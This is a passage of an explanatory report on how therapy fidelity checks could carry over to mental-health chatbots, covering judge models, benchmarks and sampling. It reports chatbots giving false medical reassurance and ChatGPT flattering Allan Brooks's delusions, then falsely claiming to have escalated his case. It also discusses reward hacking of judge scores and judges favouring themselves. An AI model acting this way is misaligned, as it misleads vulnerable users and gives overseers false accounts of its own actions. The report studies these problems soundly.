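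The usual-care group also shows how accurate the alerts would have been, because its therapists never saw them. Of the 76 clients in that group who ended reliably worse, 68 had been off track, so the alerts would have caught 89% of them. But only 11% of the 610 clients who had been off track deteriorated. An alert was a reason to look more closely at a case, but usually not a sign that treatment would fail. Some of the 68 may have gone off track only at their last session, too late for an alert to help.

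The trial can't show which part of the system helped, since therapists received the alerts and the training together. The researchers didn't check how often therapists discussed an alert with the client or a supervisor. The therapists had also volunteered, and others might have ignored the red signal.

### What other trials of feedback found

The benefit of progress feedback is small on average. De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found an effect of 0.15 standard deviations on symptoms. This means the average client whose therapist received feedback does better than about 56% of clients whose therapist didn't. Dropout was also lower with feedback.

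For clients who were not on track, the effect was 0.17, barely larger than the effect for all clients. This fits poorly with the English trial, where only clients who were not on track benefited. Some earlier meta-analyses found larger effects for these clients, but two of them included only studies by the research group that had developed the system.

Feedback may also have little effect, or even do harm, in some settings. The 2024 review by de Jong and colleagues reports no benefit and some possible harm among people with very severe problems, such as inpatients with personality disorders. In *Renewed Feedback-Informed Group Treatment for Patients with Anxiety and Depressive Disorders*, group therapy clients whose therapists received feedback felt more involved in the group, but their depression improved less than that of clients in groups without feedback.

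In most of the trials, the questionnaire that the therapist sees each week is also the one used to measure success, which would tend to inflate the results. A client who has discussed her scores with her therapist every week may start to report better ones out of politeness, or because she has learned what the questions are for.

Supervisors rarely use these scores. Teti and colleagues cite one survey in which 19.3% of clinicians discussed them in supervision, and another in which 26.5% of training-clinic directors said their clinics did. Trials of using the scores in supervision have had mixed results. Reese and colleagues found better outcomes among 110 clients when supervision used the scores, while Davidson and colleagues found no difference among 125, though treatment was shorter.

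### Which parts do the work

There is surprisingly little evidence for direct observation on its own. Schreyer and colleagues describe a trial by Smith and colleagues in which therapists with live supervision became more competent than unsupervised ones. Therapists whose supervisors listened to tapes did nearly as well, with no significant difference between the two supervised groups. In another trial, Monson and colleagues found that consultation that included listening to session recordings had almost no effect on clients' symptoms compared with no consultation. They suspected that playing the recordings left too little time to discuss the cases. Hearing a session seems to help mainly by informing the supervisor's feedback.

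Specific feedback has better support, at least for its effect on therapists. It raised competence in the German trial and seems to have helped clinicians keep their skills in the motivational interviewing trial. Neither trial shows that it improved clients' recovery.

Repeated supervision probably helps too. When Schreyer and colleagues left out trials with fewer than three supervision sessions, the effect on competence rose from 0.47 to 0.74 and became significant. But two of the three excluded trials also involved university students and compared one form of supervision with another, so the number of sessions may not explain the rise. Practising skills during supervision gave better results than usual supervision in a trial by Bearman and colleagues, but in one by Dorsey and colleagues, adding rehearsal to symptom and fidelity monitoring made no difference to adherence. *Effects of deliberate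 practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* describes a planned trial that should help clarify this, because it will test practice and feedback separately and together, and follow the trainees' clients.

Alerts seem to help only when therapists respond to them. In an earlier trial by de Jong and colleagues, only about half of the therapists actively used the feedback, and only their clients benefited. Nobody assigned those therapists to use it, so they may simply have been more conscientious. Effects on clients who are not on track also tend to be larger, at 0.35 to 0.49, when the system adds tools for identifying the problem, such as questions about motivation or the relationship with the therapist. The 2024 review also cites recent work in which alerts without such guidance had no benefit and may have demoralised people. But the studies with and without these tools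 differed in other ways, so the size of the extra benefit is uncertain.

Symptom scores also can't replace reading the conversation. If the woman waiting for her biopsy result had filled in an anxiety questionnaire the morning after the chatbot's promise, her score would probably have improved, so no alert would have appeared. Only someone who read the conversation would have found the promise.

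## Rating sessions by machine

Expert review of a therapy session often takes longer than the session itself, according to *Scaling Therapy Supervision*. At that pace, experts could read only a tiny fraction of the conversations people have with chatbots about their troubles. A judge model could read far more, but it would protect the woman waiting for her biopsy result only if it flagged the promise as a fault.

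### How a judge model works

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Software turns the recording into text. A typed conversation skips this step.
2. Researchers write out the rating scale, defining each item as they would for a human rater.
3. They often add worked examples, which are sessions that people have already rated.
4. The judge model receives the scale, the examples and the new transcript, and returns a label or score for each item, sometimes with the passages that support it.
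5. Researchers compare its ratings with experts' ratings of sessions that were not among the examples.

Without the last step, there is no way to tell whether the scores are meaningful, because a judge model will return a score for almost any item. One item in *Scaling Therapy Supervision* is whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic, although the models read only text.

Earlier systems used classifiers, which learn from rated sessions to predict ratings from patterns in the words. The same paper mentions work by Flemotomos and colleagues (2022) on motivational interviewing and by Creed and colleagues (2022) on cognitive behavioural therapy. A classifier usually needs many rated sessions and learns only the scale used to rate them. With a language model, a company can add an item such as "guarantees a medical outcome" by typing it. But the model then relies only on the wording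 and may not apply the item as an expert would.

Some researchers combine the two approaches by training a language model on clinicians' ratings. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), a judge model trained this way had a typical error of 0.82 points, compared with 1.17 for an untrained one. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o gave unstable ratings of safety and relevance, though the models tested are now old.

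### Rating therapy for psychosis

*Scaling Therapy Supervision*, published in October 2026, tested judge models on real therapy. The clients had schizophrenia or another disorder with psychosis, and attended weekly hour-long sessions meant to help them spend more time with other people. Two expert supervisors rated 30 of the 318 usable recordings on the Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis, which has 60 items in ten categories. A therapist passes an item by doing what it describes or by having good reason to leave it out. Both supervisors rated ten of the sessions, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71.

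The researchers tried three open-weight models on their own computers. They varied how many items a model scored at once and whether it had to find evidence before scoring, which gave 45 combinations. They chose a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set to score one category at a time and find evidence first. Its agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.46. When the same model scored all 60 items at once, kappa fell to 0.26.

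A larger model, Gemma 4 26B, reached 0.50 when it was given all the items at once and then criticised its first answers in a second pass. However, it rated therapists too generously on average, while the chosen model's average was almost exactly right. The researchers picked the chosen model using the same 30 sessions, so its kappa would probably be a little lower on new ones.

The chosen model rated some categories much more accurately than others. Balanced accuracy averages the share of passes and the share of failures that a rater gets right, so guessing gives 50%. The model scored 87% on social skills training, which involves role-plays that are easy to spot in a transcript, but only 55% on guided discovery, where the therapist leads a client to a conclusion through questions, and 53% on collaboration. A model this weak on guided discovery may also be poor at recognising empty reassurance,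 though nobody tested that.

The researchers also ran the model on 102 sessions from another trial, in which one therapist gave some clients cognitive behavioural therapy and others supportive contact. The cognitive behavioural therapy sessions scored significantly higher on four of the five specific skills, with guided discovery again the exception. This is good evidence that the model can tell two treatments apart, but that is easier than judging how well a therapist delivered one of them.

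Finally, the model turned its lowest ratings into written advice for the therapist. Three mental health experts gave the advice average scores between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5 for being actionable, clear and useful. They didn't score whether it was correct, and with a kappa of 0.46, some of it probably addressed mistakes the therapist hadn't made.

### Six kinds of session with ARC

Viranda and colleagues used a judge model to rate a chatbot, the voice assistant ARC. Their 80 participants, aged 65 to 80, had two sessions a day for three days. On the first day, ARC asked about their mood and then their memory, and was not supposed to give advice. The later sessions covered physical wellness, memory skills, social life and reminiscence.

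Three researchers first coded 60 sessions by hand to settle their definitions. The judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, then received the coding manual, the plan for the session and four coded examples of the same type. Its labels matched the human ones with a kappa of 0.70 on 36 coded sessions it had not seen. Viranda and colleagues analysed 449 of the study's 473 sessions for fidelity, leaving out 23 that had served as examples and one with a technical fault.

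The judge model checked whether ARC followed the session's structure, such as setting a goal at the start, and whether it delivered the required evidence-based components, such as helping the person form a plan. It also marked drift, the study's term for replies that departed from the session's plan.

| Session type | Structure delivered | Evidence-based components delivered | Replies marked as drift |
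|---|---|---|---|
| Mood check-in | 94.3% | 90.9% | 7.9% |
| Memory check-in | 94.8% | 92.2% | 11.5% |
| Memory skills | 68.1% | 80.4% | 11.4% |
| Physical wellness | 69.5% | 54.1% | 24.4% |
| Social wellness | 72.6% | 59.0% | 5.2% |
| Reminiscence | 89.0% | 85.5% | 2.0% |

The judge model marked 455 of ARC's 4,338 replies (10.5%) as drift. These episodes came from 160 sessions, and the judge found no drift in nearly two-thirds of the sessions. In just over half of the episodes, ARC did something the session's plan ruled out, such as giving advice during a check-in. Another common label was "boundary" drift, which appeared in three-quarters of the episodes in physical wellness sessions. The "boundary" label doesn't imply that anyone was harmed.

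Drift usually came later in the session. In physical wellness sessions, the rate rose from 3% in the first tenth to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. Viranda and colleagues did not test this pattern statistically. The rate peaked before the end, whereas a steady decline in fidelity would have put the peak at the end. ARC may have drifted most when the conversation turned to what the person should do, since unplanned advice is most likely then.

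The clearer failure was omission, with ARC leaving out nearly half of the required evidence-based components in physical wellness sessions. Yet on average, participants rated the assistant above the midpoint for usefulness on all three days. Unlike a judge model, they had no list of what a session should include. A judge model can search the whole session for each component on its list, but drift can take forms that no list covers.

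The judge model also rated omissions more reliably than drift. In an audit of 12 sessions, the intraclass correlation between the model and human coders was 0.82 for structure, 0.74 for evidence-based components and 0.67 for drift. In the 36-session check, the correlation for drift was 0.22. All these estimates are imprecise; the 95% interval around 0.74, for example, runs from 0.34 to 0.91.

Drift doesn't seem to explain most of the omissions. If ARC had skipped components because it was doing something else, sessions with many omissions should also have had a lot of drift. But social wellness sessions had almost as many omissions as physical wellness sessions and only about a fifth as much drift.

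### What the audit found

For the audit, a researcher who had not helped write the earlier labels coded two new sessions of each type without seeing the judge model's ratings, then settled disagreements with the study's first author. They marked 30 of ARC's replies as drift. The judge model marked 15 of those 30 and no others.

Its precision was therefore 100% (15 of 15), but its recall, the share of real cases it detected, was only 50% (15 of 30).

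If the judge model performed equally well in the full study, the 10.5% drift rate would be too low. The corrected rate would be:

observed rate × precision ÷ recall = 10.5% × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 21%

That estimate is very uncertain. Even if the 30 replies were independent tests, the true recall could plausibly be from 31% to 69%, which would put the drift rate between about 15% and 34%.

In the check on 36 other sessions, the judge model's average drift rate was 2 percentage points higher than the human one, so it did not undercount drift overall. But it often disagreed with the human labels about which sessions contained drift. It must have raised some false alarms, because its total exceeded the human total, and these offset the drift it missed. The overall figure of 10.5% may therefore be about right or about half the true rate, but the rating of any single session is unreliable either way.

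A judge model that misses half of the bad replies might still be useful to a company looking for bad conversations, because one flagged reply is enough to bring a conversation to somebody's attention. If misses were independent, the model would miss every bad reply in a conversation containing three of them only 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

Misses are unlikely to be independent, though, because the judge model applies the same interpretation of the scale to every reply. Suppose it catches 90% of unwanted advice but only 10% of excessive reassurance. If the two are equally common, its overall recall is still 50%. But if each conversation contains only one kind, the chance of missing every bad reply in a conversation falls much more slowly as bad replies accumulate than it would if misses were independent.

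| Bad replies in the conversation | Chance of missing all, independent errors | Chance of missing all, errors that depend on the kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |

Nearly all the missed conversations in the last column would involve reassurance. If a user kept asking for comfort and received five false promises, the judge model would still pass the whole conversation 59% of the time.

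### Tests by developers and clinicians

Developers use judge models mainly to test chatbots before release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's safety tests.) OpenAI's October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, includes a newer benchmark, MentalHealthBench, and a separate set of dynamic conversations with adversarial simulated users.

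More than 80 licensed experts helped develop MentalHealthBench, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI says most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, while this one also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. That makes it more relevant to someone like a frightened woman who is not in crisis. But OpenAI chooses both the tests and the results it publishes, so outside tests are a useful check.

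In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, published an independent test of 77 model variants, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with suicidal, psychotic or manic users. The conversations contained over a million messages in total and averaged about 20 each, or ten turns. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes handled role-play and creative writing about suicide poorly. Transluce also had special access to study how consumer apps differ from the programming interfaces that most testers use.

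Clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health care company, helped design VERA-MH, which tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated users, ten of whom are not at risk. A judge model answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious faults. The judge rates the chatbot on five dimensions, including whether it guides the user to human care and whether it states the limits of AI. The first fault found on a dimension determines its rating, so the developer can see what went wrong.

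An early version did less well in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), where 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations and agreed relatively little with one another. The team then refined the judge model and narrowed the questions. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 conversations. The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Four judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the clinicians' majority rating.

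The judge models still missed 15 to 23% of the behaviour that most clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", so some conversations had no obvious right answer.

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) covers ordinary therapy-like conversations and leaves out crises. In the study, 12 models talked to 50 simulated patients, and a judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. Every model averaged below 4, and scores fell when conversations went from 20 messages to 40. One of the psychologists who reviewed conversations complained that the AI "kept patients in their comfort zone", which reinforced avoidance. Waller makes much the same complaint about therapists.

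Four psychologists and the judge model rated the same conversations, and Pombal and colleagues compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 between pairs of psychologists, and from 0.16 to 0.42 between the judge model and each psychologist. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means that two raters put 70% of pairs of conversations in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The judge model therefore agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was fairly low.

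Clinicians also had doubts about the simulated users in both tests. They rated the communication of VERA-MH's users as only somewhat realistic. One psychologist found the MindEval patients too easy to work with because they shared everything quickly and accepted suggestions at once. A frightened real client may resist, and a chatbot that does well with an agreeable simulated patient could still give way to that client.

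### Why a judge model can seem better than clinicians

Some studies report that a judge model agrees with clinicians more often than clinicians agree with one another. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models on simulated conversations, most of which involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The judge model, GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%.

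The comparison favours the judge model, because a consensus cancels out some of each clinician's errors. Suppose that clinicians answer a yes-or-no item correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A majority of three will be right 97.2% of the time, so a judge model exactly as accurate as one clinician will agree with the majority on about 88% of items, six points more than two clinicians agree with each other. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians in the VERA-MH study, the overall alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

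K-Bench's figures are also raw percentages, uncorrected for chance. GPT-4o matched the consensus on 100% of items about clinical judgement, but the models' average score on that dimension was 99.8 out of 100. If the transcripts used to check GPT-4o were similar, a judge that passed everything would have done almost as well. GPT-4o matched the consensus 77.5% of the time on the harder task of rating how severe a suicide risk was.

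*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots with simulated teenagers, shows how an overall agreement figure can mislead. Its judge model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of ratings, but most of those ratings only concerned whether a criterion applied to the conversation. For the 58 ratings where a criterion did apply and the judge had to assess the chatbot's response, alpha was 0.66.

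Judge models also seem worse at rating warmth than safety. In *Lost in Delusion*, three judge models agreed with human raters fairly well on safety (alpha 0.74 to 0.86) but much less on empathy (0.17 to 0.57). So a company that used a judge model to reduce its chatbot's false promises would get less reliable ratings of whether the chatbot had become cold.

### When the judge resembles the chatbot

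OpenAI made both the model behind ARC and the model that rated it. In K-Bench, GPT-4o played the patients and also judged the replies. Such arrangements are convenient but carry two risks.

A judge model may favour itself. Pombal and colleagues compared rankings by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those by their usual judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 ranked itself higher than Claude did in 72% of conversations, by 1.58 places on average, while Gemini ranked itself slightly lower. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o agreed with clinicians most closely when it rated conversations with GPT-4o, but those conversations may have been easier to rate, since the other judge models did about equally well on them. Bentley and colleagues recommend against letting a model judge itself and suggest pooling ratings from several judge models.

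Shared blind spots are harder to detect because they needn't involve favouritism. If both the chatbot and the judge model have been trained to treat "everything will turn out all right" as a kind thing to write, the chatbot will write it and the judge will pass it. The judge would be just as lenient with every other company's chatbot, so its rankings could be fair even though it missed the fault in all of them.

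Running the same judge model again would not help, because it would mostly repeat its mistakes. In the VERA-MH study, repeated runs of one model agreed with each other at 0.92 to 0.98, well above the model's agreement with clinicians.

A judge from another company is a better choice, but it may not be independent. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which come from different developers, agreed more closely than any other pair of judge models in that study, at 0.87. Suppose two judge models each miss 20% of harmful replies. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%, but if they fail on the same replies, both will miss 20%. Somebody therefore still has to check the replies that both judges passed against human ratings.

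The human raters may also have blind spots. All six clinicians in the VERA-MH study worked for Spring Health, which developed the test. The ARC study's first author helped write its session plans and coding manual, and helped decide which audited replies counted as drift. A clinician who didn't help write the scale might find faults that the judge model and its designers missed.

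## Checks that could carry over to chatbots

Suppose a company runs a support chatbot that has 100,000 conversations a month, many with people like the woman waiting for her biopsy result. The company could borrow several of the practices that keep therapists to a treatment. Without a trial in chatbot users, the case for each practice depends on its effect on therapists, tests with simulated users, and whether the company can meet the conditions the practice requires.

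### A written role

A clinician can rate a session because the manual states what the treatment includes and excludes. Chatbots already run on written instructions, so this should carry over easily if each entry is specific enough for two raters to judge a borderline reply the same way. The company's entry on guarantees might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Prescribed | Acknowledge the fear, admit what nobody knows yet, and mention who could find out |
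| Proscribed | Predict a result the chatbot hasn't seen, or promise that the user is safe |
| Example that passes | The sixth reply, which gave general odds and referred her to her doctor |
| Example that fails | The eighteenth reply ("You're going to be fine. I promise.") |
| Rule for doubtful cases | Mark a minor fault if a guess reads like a finding, as in the twelfth reply |

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a published description of a more general role. In it, the company commits to telling people the important rules behind its models' behaviour. The spec has to cover everything ChatGPT does, so a support product would need its own narrower manual.

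Borrowing a scale written for therapists would save work but could set the wrong standard. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) applied the motivational interviewing scale to three models. All three scored above 4 out of 5 on every overall rating and made between 2.8 and 8.7 reflections for each question. The scale counts two or more as good practice, but a client would probably find it maddening if her therapist restated her words nearly nine times for every question. The paper also assumes that fidelity leads to better results, which the meta-analyses of therapy support only weakly.

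### Raters outside the product team

Therapists tend to overrate their own work, and a company has at least as much reason to. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Independent raters need to have no stake in the score and to see real user conversations, which outside testers seldom can. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that outside testers also almost never use the ordinary chat interface. It compared that interface with the programming interfaces testers prefer, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

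A judge model can do much of the transcript reading. In *TherapyGym* (2026), Huang, Chbeir and colleagues developed one for cognitive behavioural therapy using simulated conversations, then tried it on 133 sessions led by human clinicians, which other people had already labelled as high or low quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores averaged 0.41 for the high-quality sessions and 0.13 for the low-quality ones. This is encouraging, though recognising a poor session is easier than spotting one false promise in a good one.

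### Early and late turns

Trials draw recordings from the beginning, middle and end of treatment, and a chatbot company has a similar reason to spread its checks through a conversation. Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that mental health risk in chatbot use develops over time. But more than half of the open-weight models' breaches in MindEth-Bench came within the first two turns, so a company that read only the endings would miss many breaches. Raters judging a late reply also need to see the conversation before it, because whether "I'm here for you" is harmless can depend on what the user has just written.

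Whether the company samples conversations or single replies also affects what it finds. Suppose 990 conversations contain ten replies each and another ten contain 1,000 each. If the company samples conversations at random, each pick has a 1% chance of being a long one. If it samples replies, about half will come from the ten long conversations. Sampling conversations is the right way to estimate how many go wrong, but sampling replies shows much more of what happens late in the long ones.

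### How many conversations to read

If 1% of conversations contain a breach, each random one has a 99% chance of being clean. For n conversations:

chance of seeing at least one breach = 1 − 0.99^n

If 1% of conversations contain a breach, the chance of finding at least one in n conversations is 1 − 0.99^n. For that chance to be 95%, 0.99^n must be 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 298.1, and the company must read 299 conversations. The number grows quickly when breaches are rarer or the rater misses some of them.

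| Conversations with a breach | Needed if the rater catches every breach | Needed if the rater catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Reading 300 conversations and finding no breaches would therefore suggest that the rate is below about 1%. For this company, that could still mean nearly 1,000 bad conversations a month. A sample of 300 is also too small to measure the rate well. If the reviewers found three breaches, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

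The company can find more breaches with the same effort by reading risky conversations first. These might include long conversations, those where the user keeps asking for reassurance, and those the judge model has flagged. Suppose they make up 10,000 of the month's 100,000 conversations and contain 600 of its 1,000 breaches. The breach rate among them is 6%, so reading 300 of them should turn up about 18 breaches, compared with three in a random sample of the same size. Reading 49 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

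But if the company then announced that 6% of its conversations contain a breach, it would overstate the problem sixfold. The figure could also change whenever somebody adjusted the filter, even if the chatbot stayed the same. To estimate the overall rate, the company has to sample the other 90,000 conversations too and weight each group by its size:

0.10 × 6% + 0.90 × 0.44% = 1%

The second term is hard to estimate precisely. If the reviewers read 150 of the low-risk conversations, they would find no breach about half the time, and the estimate would then be about 0.6%. The random sample can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, which a filter built around known warning signs won't find.

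### Recalibrating the judge

Judge models need recalibrating just as human raters do. A judge model doesn't tire, but its developer may update it, the company running the chatbot may replace it, and users may start bringing different problems. Huang and colleagues had three judge models score the same conversations with an untrained chatbot, and the average scores were 0.19, 0.31 and 0.44. Switching from the lowest-scoring judge to the highest-scoring one would more than double the chatbot's score, even if its replies stayed the same.

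Recalibration requires clinicians who did not write the manual and who rate conversations before seeing the judge's verdict. They should include some conversations that the judge passed, although at a breach rate of 1% they could read many of these without finding a breach it missed. The company could mix in older conversations with known breaches to check both the judge and the clinicians. Any schedule for recalibration would be a guess, but every change of judge model would be an obvious time to do it.

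### Asking users what happened next

A thumbs-up right after the eighteenth reply would measure the user's relief. OpenAI had a similar problem with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 for being too flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users' ratings of a chatbot are also not necessarily linked to fidelity or clinical improvement, according to the motivational interviewing benchmark.

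The company could instead ask the woman a week later whether she went to her appointment, whether she has talked to anyone else about it, and what she thought the chatbot told her about the result. The last answer would reveal whether she mistook a guess for a medical conclusion, which a transcript can't show.

Follow-up questions only work if people reply, and those who came to harm or stopped using the product may be the least likely to. Comparing users is also difficult, because the most frightened people probably ask for the most promises and might have skipped their appointments anyway. Trials of outcome monitoring in therapy found a small average benefit, but nobody appears to have tested follow-up questions as a safeguard for chatbot users. Asking a user about her appointment might help simply by reminding her of it.

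### Detection without action

As in therapy, an alert probably does little good unless somebody responds to it. The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, suggests how badly things can go when nobody does. In May 2025, with ChatGPT's encouragement, Brooks came to believe that he had discovered a formula of limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the exchange lasted 300 hours and that Brooks held these beliefs for about three weeks before another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him let go of them.

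With Brooks's permission, Adler analysed the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). Adler ran ChatGPT's messages through safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed and publicly released as part of research with MIT. Futurism reports that the classifiers marked more than 85% of the messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique.

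So the tools could detect the pattern, at least afterwards. It is less clear whether they would have worked well as an alarm, because Adler applied them to a case already known to have gone wrong. Kroll made the same objection to the idea of a slippery slope in therapy. If the classifiers also flagged agreement in half of all harmless conversations, a single flag would be very weak evidence of a problem, though a rate of 85% over three weeks might still stand out.

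Once Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation, and a few hours later it wrote that the case was marked for human review as a high-severity incident. These claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither trigger a human review nor see whether the conversation had been flagged automatically.

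Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff and described severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. When he asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team, he received general advice about chatbots making mistakes. Brooks later sued, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that OpenAI knew its product would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis. The support emails alone are evidence that a human support channel can fail even when the user has already detected the problem.

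It is still unclear whether the classifiers were running at the time. Adler told Nolan that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". This could mean that they flagged the messages and nobody acted, or that OpenAI never ran them on live conversations. Futurism notes that OpenAI had not said whether it used them. In a passage about sexual material involving children, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, backed by human review. The company can evidently run live checks, but these accounts don't establish whether it runs them for excessive agreement, what would set off an alert, or who would receive it.

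OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved the model's responses to distress and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions. The part of its reply that Nolan quotes doesn't mention the classifiers.

The case suggests that the manual for the invented support product should also forbid the chatbot from claiming to have reported anything, and that every kind of alert needs a named person to receive it and a deadline for a response.

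### Reminders, fresh starts and second opinions

After an alert, the simplest correction is to remind the chatbot of its role. The best comparison of reminders, *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, used simulated students with ADHD, so it bears only indirectly on support chatbots. Four models played a student telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Judge models scored how strongly the student showed symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end of the conversation.

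| Correction | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder of the role | 22–27% |
| The full role description again | 35–38% |
| An instruction about the specific behaviour that had drifted | 87% |

These figures cover only the part of the conversation after corrections could begin. Even with specific instructions, the average fell from 26.6 to 18.9 over the whole conversation. Sending reminders only after signs of drift worked no better overall than sending them on a schedule, perhaps because the drift had to grow large before it triggered a reminder.

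The specific instructions came from a monitoring model that compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start. Supervisors' feedback works in much the same way. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, a model took a therapist's three weakest areas and the relevant passages from the session, and wrote one suggestion for each area about what to do differently next time. For the twelfth reply in the invented conversation, an instruction might read: "You implied that the result will be good. You can't know that. Correct it gently and ask who could be with her this week."

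The 87% probably overstates how well this method works, though. The monitoring model was given the same item scores that the researchers used to measure success, so it could target exactly what they would measure next. The student's friend, a neutral partner, also gave the models less to resist than the woman would, since she is pleading for a promise.

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier messages from the chatbot's context. Adler recommends nudging users to do this after very long sessions, which makes sense if a model copies its own poor replies or loses track of its instructions. However, if the chatbot has stored a note that the user prefers reassurance, that note will carry over. Starting over may also lose important information, such as a remark about suicide two hours earlier, and a frightened person could feel that the chatbot has hung up on them. None of the drift experiments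 tested a fresh start with real users in distress.

A second model could also review each reply. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes an evaluator that checks every user message and every reply for signs of a one-sided emotional attachment, taking the whole conversation into account. It is a feasibility study, so it doesn't show that users benefit. Frequent checking also produces more false alarms. If the reviewer flags 2% of sound replies, each independently, it will interrupt about a third of conversations with 20 sound replies (1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33). That may be acceptable if an interruption only means a rewritten sentence, but not if it ends the conversation.

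Handing the conversation to a person makes sense when a rewrite can't deal with the danger. The company would need trained staff on duty at one in the morning, and the chatbot must not announce a handover until somebody has accepted it. A company that can edit its model's activations could also use activation capping.

For the woman with the biopsy, the company could combine these corrections as follows.

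1. The judge model reads the draft of the eighteenth reply before she sees it and marks the guarantee.
2. The software holds the draft and gives the chatbot a specific instruction for a second attempt.
3. If the second draft also contains a guarantee, the software sends a reply that clinicians wrote in advance. It admits that the chatbot can't know the result and suggests calling the clinic in the morning.
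4. If she has mentioned suicide or seems to have lost touch with reality, the software offers her a person to talk to.
5. The software logs the breach. If guarantees become more common, developers change the instructions or retrain the model, then send the same messages to the old and new versions.

Nobody has tested this sequence. The second step is the most likely to go wrong unnoticed, because a chatbot that has just received a correction may write a reply that is accurate but cold. The monthly sample would therefore need to include rewritten replies.

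### Fidelity scores as training rewards

Instead of correcting replies one at a time, a developer can train the chatbot to earn higher fidelity scores. Huang and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3-4B, which practised cognitive behavioural therapy on simulated patients. After each conversation, the judge model calculated a reward:

reward = sum of nine skill scores − 0.1 × number of safety violations

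Each skill score ran from 0 to 1. The four possible violations were giving medical advice and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious trouble with daily functioning.

Clinicians then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the average rate of violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. When the researchers retrained the model without the safety penalty, skill still rose to 0.53, but the judge model found violations at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.13 with the penalty. A chatbot can evidently learn to use therapy techniques more skilfully and still fail to respond to a crisis, unless the reward covers both.

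A chatbot trained to raise a score may become good only at getting high scores from the judge. Huang and colleagues checked for this. Inserting therapy jargon into replies did not raise the score. Two judge models not used in training also preferred the trained version, as did an outside clinician who rated ten conversations from each version. However, all the patients were simulated, and each conversation had at most five messages from each side.

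The four violations that the reward penalizes don't include false promises, and that gap matters for the woman with the biopsy. The researchers also left guided discovery, which is nearly the opposite of a comforting promise, out of the nine skills because clinicians had agreed so poorly when rating it. The judge model's score for guided discovery still rose from below 0.1 to above 0.7 with two other kinds of simulated patient, a hint that training on related skills may carry over. But a developer shouldn't count on that for false promises and would do better to add them to the penalty.

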